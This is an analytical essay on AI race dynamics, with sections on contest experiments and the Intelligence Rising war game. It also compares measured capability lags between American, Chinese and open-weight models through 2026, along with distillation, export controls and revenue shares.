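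Real players usually spend more than theory predicts in lotteries and in all-pay auctions with three or more bidders, but they don't reliably overspend in auctions with two. In both lotteries and auctions, individual players' spending also varies more than theory predicts. Theory does better with rank-order tournaments, where output depends on both effort and luck and the highest output wins. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt found in 1987 that average effort in these tournaments was close to the prediction.

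Between two rivals, decisiveness probably affects spending less than theory predicts, because players already spend more than predicted in the lottery. For example, if lottery players each spent 37.5 instead of the predicted 25, moving to the auction would raise spending by only a third instead of doubling it.

Players might overspend because they dislike being behind. Under Grieco's formula, a player in the two-person lottery would spend

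25 × (1 + 2k) ÷ (1 + k)

which is 25 at k = 0 and 37.5 at k = 1. But the average bid in the two-person auction should then rise by the same factor, from 50 to 75, and players do not reliably overspend there. Concern for relative gains is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although experiments that cap bids at the value of the prize would hide some of its effect.

Decisiveness also affects how much risk people take. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites tournament experiments in which players often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. It adds that the results depend on players' standing, gender and earlier wins and losses. Few experiments have let players race over many rounds while risks build up, though Zizzo ran a repeated patent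 race in 2002.

### Safe and unsafe moves in a repeated race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

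A winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers faced no such risk and kept their earnings from each round.

In the race models' terms, m is infinite here and the loser gets none of the prize, so even the smallest lead is extremely valuable. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once takes a 10% risk of a setback but otherwise wins outright, earning 99 on average. If the prize were split 60 to 40 between winner and loser, the same choice would earn only 63 on average.

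The experiment shows how people behave when a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Every pair played for the same prize under the same rule, so we can't tell from it how behaviour changes with how decisive a lead is.

| Cap on setback risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Unsafe choices predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 100% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 100% |
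| 90% | 136 | 56% | 0% |

The predictions come from a simplified game in which players have only four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or copying the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. At a 60% cap, two players who always choose Unsafe tie and earn about 27 each on average, after allowing for setbacks. At 90% they earn about 7. A player who starts Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival loses the race but keeps about 17, more than from tying. The prediction reverses between these two caps, but real players behaved the same at both. They were more careful than predicted at the lower caps and much less careful at the highest.

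Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected players to choose Safe more often at the 90% cap than at 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing that many players opened with Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe more often at this cap, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after controlling for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The cap was not the only difference between the groups, because the players at the 10% cap played months later and about 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap and 43% at the 90% cap.

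The findings about rivalry come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. In their model without interactions between the variables, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. The planned analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, found a weaker effect. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds were only about a third higher after the rival chose Unsafe, and this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

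Race position had a less consistent effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in the fullest model. Without a control for the player's opening move, the figure is 21% and no longer statistically significant. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that each step of lead raised the odds by about a fifth. In the models without interactions, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The evidence that followers gamble, as they do in the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Liu, is therefore limited to players who had just chosen Safe.

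Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. It reproduces the rough pattern across the three caps, but only when players hardly respond to earnings. At the best-fitting setting, a player has a 62% chance of switching to a strategy that earned 50 units more, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. Because this is close to random copying, the model explains little about why people race.

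### Intelligence Rising

War games let people choose from far more than two moves. In 2017 and 2018, researchers from Cambridge and Oxford began work on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, summarise what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

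Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years, during which a team takes up to two actions of its own devising and divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree. The tree ends in "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI. The facilitator decides what each action achieves, often by rolling dice, and a team that deploys the final system rolls to find out whether it is safe.

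More than one team often reached the final technology on the last turn, a pattern the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". The rules explain part of this, which weakens it as evidence that leads are short. Each turn covers two years, so a team 18 months behind can finish in the same turn as the leader. In some games a team had also published the key breakthrough, or the facilitator had introduced it as an independent discovery.

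Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games, and it also kept teams close. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The research lead was then of limited use because the rival could steal the research. Occasionally a team gained a decisive strategic advantage through cyber power alone, and the game ended before anyone had built the final system.

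In "quite a few" games, the runner-up, usually a government acting as a bloc with its companies, attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the final system. A few games ended in nuclear war or other uses of nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the runner-up saw the leader's success as a threat to its existence because it had no guarantee of staying independent afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that real states are more likely to start a preventive war if a rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them.

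Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see agreements that protect each side's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. Such an agreement would lower the winner's advantage without making the race less decisive. But the winner could break it after deployment, when the loser might be unable to punish the breach. They say rivals would have to build technical safeguards into the AI systems and inspect each other's most sensitive work to rule this out.

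No team delayed deploying the final system over an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered the option in almost every game and many players knew a lot about AI risk. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually cheated. But the facilitator sometimes asked each team in secret whether it would comply or defect, which may have given players the idea of cheating.

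The game's designers chose the prize for winning. The technology tree has an end point, and teams can meet their victory conditions by reaching the final system or by accumulating cyber or military power. The game stops soon after deployment, and the facilitator narrates what happens next. Nobody plays the following years, in which a follower might catch up, so the game cannot test whether a lead lasts. There might have been fewer attacks if the rules had allowed the loser to build the same system a turn later and keep most of the benefits.

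Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) overstates the evidence when it says the project validates fears of reckless competition. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe most patterns with words such as "common" and give few counts. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI.

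The games are better evidence about how people act when they believe the final system will settle everything. Players who believed this sometimes chose war over coming second. Most were not officials and faced no real consequences, so a government might be more cautious.

### What leaders say about winning

American policy documents describe AI as a race that somebody will win. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the country and its allies win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who collect these statements, report that most leaders of the big AI companies also favour racing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends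 on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

Officials who call for winning the AI race may hold very different beliefs about how decisive a lead would be. One might expect the winner to enjoy a few years of higher exports, while another expects permanent military dominance. Both would want to win, but only the second has reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid losing. Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world is much more specific, because it implies almost total conversion of capability into power.

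Some who make these statements also stand to gain from them. OpenAI has argued that certain regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, would damage America's chances against China. An essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Both may be sincere, but a company that wants fewer rules or more investment would say the same whether or not it thought a lead would last. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what their speakers believe.

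Stated beliefs can influence rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race to AGI has begun, and they think racing makes sense only if the other side is certain to race, which they consider implausible. They also argue that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If a mutual pause depends on trust, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a government that publicly commits to winning makes that trust harder to build, even if it never speeds up its AI development.

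Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 shows that someone can want democracies to win the AI race and still want to slow down. The two aims are consistent if democracies have time to spare, like the leader in Gan's model, which could slow down a great deal without being overtaken. His position would be much harder to defend if a lead of a few weeks decided the outcome.

Players of Intelligence Rising were often sceptical that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the East India Company's power in the 1700s as a precedent. They suggest the players may have been judging markets realistically, or may have found such an extreme outcome hard to imagine. The teams that attacked a front-runner evidently took dominance by a rival bloc more seriously.

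## Measured leads between AI developers and countries, 2023 to 2026

In Gan's model the follower starts six months behind, a figure Gan took from a scenario, but real lags can also be measured. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, companies, researchers and two governments have tested hundreds of models, and the results show how soon rivals matched each advance. Estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trailed in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in how the lag was estimated.

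### Ways of measuring a lead

The simplest measure of a lead is the calendar lag, the number of months between the leader and the follower first reaching the same score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). If one company's model first solves 60% of the problems in January and a rival's does so in June, the lag is five months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, so it doesn't rely on any single test. Epoch AI, which builds the index, puts GPT-5 at 150. To convert a gap in points into months, one needs the rate at which scores rise. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap equals about six months.

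METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated a horizon of about an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached roughly that level in February 2025, more than eight months earlier.

All three measures are misleading when a test saturates, meaning that the best models already solve nearly everything in it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language,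 V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics scores alone would suggest that DeepSeek had almost caught up.

When a benchmark saturates, the measured calendar lag between leader and follower is too short, because the leader's later gains no longer show. Saturation also pushes scores in a simple index closer together. A time horizon saturates when models can finish the longest tasks in the set. After that, the leader's true horizon could be far above its measured one, while the follower's measured horizon is still rising.

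CAISI deals with this by estimating each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together, and using the gap between the two to calculate the chance of a correct answer. A problem that every model solves then gives almost no evidence about which model is better. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten. V4 Pro is at 800 and GPT-5.5 is at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a problem half of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

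Developers can also tune a model to public tests, for example by training it on similar problems. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On a set CAISI fixed in advance, which included unpublished tests, it was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Epoch AI reduces the effect of hand-picked scores by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but it accepts that developers can still optimise for particular benchmarks. Time horizons are harder to tune for because METR keeps most of its tasks private, but METR has tested few Chinese models.

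### How long a model stays in front

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts any rise in the best estimate as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant rises.

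A model typically stays at the top for seven weeks, and the model that replaces it can come from the same company. Epoch's scores and release dates imply that OpenAI held first place from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two spells of about three weeks when Google led, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3 Pro. The margins were often tiny. OpenAI retook the lead in December 2025 with a score of 154.7 against Google's 153.4, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier.

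The same company was nearly always in front, with a rival a few weeks behind. A seven-week tenure suggests that no company pulled far ahead. It is poor evidence that leadership changes hands at random, as it would in a race with a contest decisiveness near zero. All of these leaders were American companies, so the gap to the first Chinese or freely downloadable model matters more in a race between countries.

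### Open-weight followers

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. Later gaps were much shorter. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 3 months, or 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025, and by 4 months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026.

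Those figures rest on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from resampled test results. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch treats the two as level, even though the open model is probably worse. When Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag for 2026 grows from four months to six. The 8-point gap implies a similar lag, since the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Six or seven months therefore seems a fairer estimate for early 2026 than four.

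In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. The attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. An earlier edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a gap of 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data.

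The effect of the measurement method is clearest for one model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disagreed, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a third measure, the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

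| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
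| Epoch AI, best estimate of index score | Gemini 3 Pro (slightly higher) | 7 |

The lag tends to be longer on longer tasks and on tests the developer could not prepare for. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test, although Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was ahead of Opus 4.6's successor.

Even a correct calendar lag does not show how far a model trails the leading one. By the time GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

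### The United States and China

CAISI reported in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model up to then but still behind the leading American models. In May 2026, it concluded that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Its tests of GLM-5.2 two months later imply a lead of about six months, so the gap may have narrowed, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

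Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in website-coding tests on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

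*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran together. Given 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never built an attack that let it run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In the multi-step attack test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only a handful of closed models could do a few months earlier.

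These results are consistent. Users comparing two web pages may be unable to tell a frontier model from one slightly behind it, whereas a chain of 32 steps magnifies small differences. If one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 95%, the first finishes all 32 steps 73% of the time and the second only 19%. A state worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to results on long chains.

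Kimi K3 also fell in the rankings, from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A follower's measured lag is shortest on the day it releases its best model and grows until its next release.

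Some estimates give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, 9% in May, and 10% to 15% on average over the previous year. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. A month later Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28%. New releases explain some of the difference between these estimates, as does a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its index. The same percentage can also represent different gaps in ability. A model that scores 97 against a rival's 100 is 3% behind, as is one that scores 48.5 against 50, but the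 first pair may differ far more in what they can do reliably.

Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, a projection based on tighter American restrictions. Nobody has yet measured a lag of that size for late 2026.

The size of the lead has become important in the debate about slowing down. Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development by no more than their lead, so a four-month lead would allow at most half as much slowing as an eight-month one. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian doubts that any measured lead would be enough to reassure Washington, because fear of China also comes from things that benchmarks do not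 cover. If Qian is right, better measurements would do less to make a slowdown possible than Amodei's rule suggests.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of fast catch-up came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI published o1's test scores but hid its raw reasoning and did not explain in detail how it was trained. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview.

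DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fairly simple method. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Over many rounds the model learns to reason at greater length and to check its own work. OpenAI's announcement showed competitors that long reasoning was worth spending money on, though it did not describe this method.

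The version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index, almost the same as OpenAI's full o1, which was then five months old. By that time OpenAI had released o3, which scored about 147, so DeepSeek still trailed OpenAI.

DeepSeek's costs attracted even more attention than its speed. The company reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, had cost about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so a newcomer would have to spend more. The cost of a given capability did fall, however. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a sixth as much computing power to train V3 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and V3 scored 7 points higher.

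Running models has become cheaper as well. In AISI's hacking tests, tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with V4 Pro. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's cost advantage because Opus 4.5 was an expensive model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

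Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, other developers could run it, modify it and train their own models on its answers. DeepSeek itself used R1's output to improve smaller models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. Open release spreads a capability to everyone at once, including the leaders, who could also study R1's published method. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

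### Distillation, hiring and theft

A follower can distill a leader's model without any cooperation from the leader beyond selling access. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains on the answers, each of which is a worked example that would otherwise need an expert or a long search. The follower still has to build a capable base model first, and it can't start distilling until the leader offers a model to customers.

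Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that the web data used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This kind of indirect copying is hard to avoid once AI text is widespread online.

Anthropic made more specific accusations in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their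 progress depends on distillation, Tom's Hardware reports.

The accusers have reasons to stress distillation, because if it explains China's progress, American companies need government protection and export controls have not failed. Nobody outside the companies can check how much a model gained from copied answers. Gan's estimate that about 80% of a follower's progress comes from diffusion follows from assumed lags, so it is not evidence of how much distillation contributed.

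The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at ordinary tasks. American developers add safeguards to their public models that block many hacking requests, so a developer that distilled those models would collect plenty of good website code and few working attacks. But Moonshot AI may simply have put less effort into hacking, and the test results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

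People carry knowledge between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025, and its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. Meta also owns a very large number of chips, so hiring explains only part of that result. Staff move much more freely between companies in California than between the United States and China, which may help explain why American companies trail each other by weeks while Chinese companies trail them by months.

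Theft could shorten a lead far more abruptly. A rival that stole a finished model's weights would match that model the same day, without spending as much as the leader. No developer has publicly confirmed that this has happened to a leading closed model. The known cases involve other secrets. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking confidential files about the company's AI data centres. Stolen weights would be a one-time gain, because they do not show how to train the next model, while stolen research methods would keep helping.

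### What lengthens a lead

The leaders have much more computing power, which they use to train bigger models and run more experiments. Epoch's estimates of training compute give an idea of the difference, although Epoch marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
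| DeepSeek V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

The United States has tried to preserve this difference by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on chips that Nvidia had adapted to meet the first version of the rules and that a later version banned. R1 therefore shows that the early controls did not keep DeepSeek more than four months behind, but not how short the lag would have been without them.

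Chinese companies have also got around export controls by renting computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If both reports are right, the new rules are having an effect. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which would make it less vulnerable to the controls in the long run. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the export rules contributed, because American companies have also been making distillation harder.

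Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to catch up by copying a leader's work or hiring its staff. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method in 2023, and leading companies have since published less about their best models. When a company hides its model's raw reasoning, rivals who train on the model's outputs, a practice called distillation, see only the final answers and not the steps. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble as a result.

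A developer can also hold back the model itself, so that followers cannot query it and therefore cannot distil it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding software flaws.

### Cheaper compute and who benefits

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that falling costs spread AI capabilities without necessarily erasing leads. They described two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer also gets more performance for the money it already spends. The biggest spenders can therefore reach new capabilities first, and may stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

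Suppose the leader spends 16 times as much as the follower, and the effective training each dollar buys doubles every six months. After two years, or four doublings, the follower can buy as much effective training as the leader can today, but by then the leader can buy 16 times as much as that. The follower therefore always trails by two years. If each doubling adds the same number of points to a model's score, the gap in points never changes.

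The record since 2023 fits the general pattern. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute, an example of the access effect. The performance effect shows in the frontier score, which rose from 126 to 161 between March 2023 and June 2026 without a Chinese or open-weight model taking first place. The frontier's average lead over open-weight models was 7 points before October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, so more efficient training did not close the gap.

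The size of the lag fits less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5 eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the training compute. If software efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, the range of the earlier estimates, a developer with a seventh of the compute should need between 10 and 25 months to catch up, even with access to every improvement the leader had. Catching up in eight and a half months would require software efficiency to grow about fifteenfold a year. DeepSeek may have been more efficient than OpenAI, or it may have gained from distillation, which isn't counted as training compute. Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training compute could also be several times too high. The comparison suggests that followers had some help beyond general software progress, but that estimate is too speculative to show how much.

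Using the most compute doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch estimates that xAI used about eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 still scored 3 points lower. Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument concerns what developers with a lot of compute can do, and some of those developers use it badly.

The argument also has little bearing on tasks with a ceiling, such as finding every serious flaw in a piece of software. The follower later reaches the same useful level as the leader, so the access effect dominates. It is unclear how many of the abilities that matter for military power have such a ceiling.

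### Unreleased systems and sudden jumps

Every figure so far compares models that outsiders could test. The lead that would matter to a rival government is between the systems that developers actually have, including those they have not released. The two differ by how long each side waits before release:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the public lag is four months, and the leader keeps its models in-house for four months before release and the follower for one, then the true lag is seven months.

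OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024 but released the model almost four months later, on 16 April 2025, and may have changed it in between. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's best open model was still slightly below o3 in December 2025. Kimi K2.5 was above it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement. Epoch AI warns that its lag estimate may be too short because closed developers sometimes keep their best models back. Chinese companies could be doing the same, in which case the public figures would overstate the American lead. Outsiders have no data on how long either side holds models back, and they know even less about systems that governments may have built in secret.

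A measured lag also covers only advances that followers have already matched, so expecting the usual lag to hold for the latest models in July 2026 was a forecast. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is based on open-weight models matching models from November 2025 and February 2026, and AISI said this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, was still well below the best American models.

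A constant lag also hides the growing difference in capability that comes with accelerating progress. In the scenario Gan uses, the leader crosses the whole capability scale in 18 months but needs about 15 of them for the first half. By Gan's formula, a follower three months behind trails by only 4% of the scale when the leader is three months in, but by half the scale when the leader reaches the top. The calendar lag is three months in both cases. An index would show the difference only if its tests were hard enough for the leader's new system and someone outside the company could run them.

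## Whether a capability lead becomes market, economic or military power

From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI had the top-scoring model on Epoch AI's index for all but about six weeks. Anthropic still caught up with it financially in that time, which suggests that a lead in capability does not turn directly into money.

### Revenue

Run-rate revenue is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year, for example the latest month multiplied by twelve. The two companies have announced these figures:

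| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | About $1 billion | 86% |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | About $9 billion | 69% |
| March–April 2026 | About $24 billion | Over $30 billion | 44% |

OpenAI's share of its and Anthropic's combined revenue roughly halved in fifteen months, whereas the leader's share should grow in a winner-take-all market. Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses, especially from programmers, who will pay for a model that is slightly better at their own work regardless of its scores on other tests.

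The sales figures in the last row are unaudited, and the companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full price customers pay for its models through Amazon or Google, while OpenAI reportedly counts only its own share of sales made through Microsoft. OpenAI has claimed that this adds about $8 billion to Anthropic's figure. Without that amount, Anthropic would be at $22 billion, slightly behind OpenAI. By either method, a six-to-one gap shrank to near parity. Later reports give far higher figures for both companies but don't settle which is ahead.

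Customers don't switch AI suppliers easily. A programmer can point software at another company's model with small changes, but the buyer then has to test everything again. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Anthropic could still catch up because about 87% of the spending was new. The companies' combined run rate rose from $7 billion at the end of 2024 to $54 billion in the last row of the table. Once growth slows, the same reluctance to switch would protect whichever company is ahead, and its lead could last much longer than any since 2023.

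Competition also pushes down the price of a given capability. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-4. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, which scored 24 points higher on Epoch's index. A developer can still charge a high price for something nobody else sells. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a premium that should last about as long as its lead.

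Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so three or four of them may well keep most of the market. The second-place company has nevertheless brought in tens of billions of dollars a year, which puts the commercial winner's advantage far below 1. This comparison is less informative about a race between countries because both companies are American, and a Chinese official could read the same table as showing one country taking all the revenue.

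### Use across the economy

A country gains little from a good model that its firms don't use. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI to produce goods or services rose from about 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, while the top score on Epoch's index rose by 24 points. The share later jumped to roughly 18% because the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. Neither wording measures how extensively a firm uses AI, so a company where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

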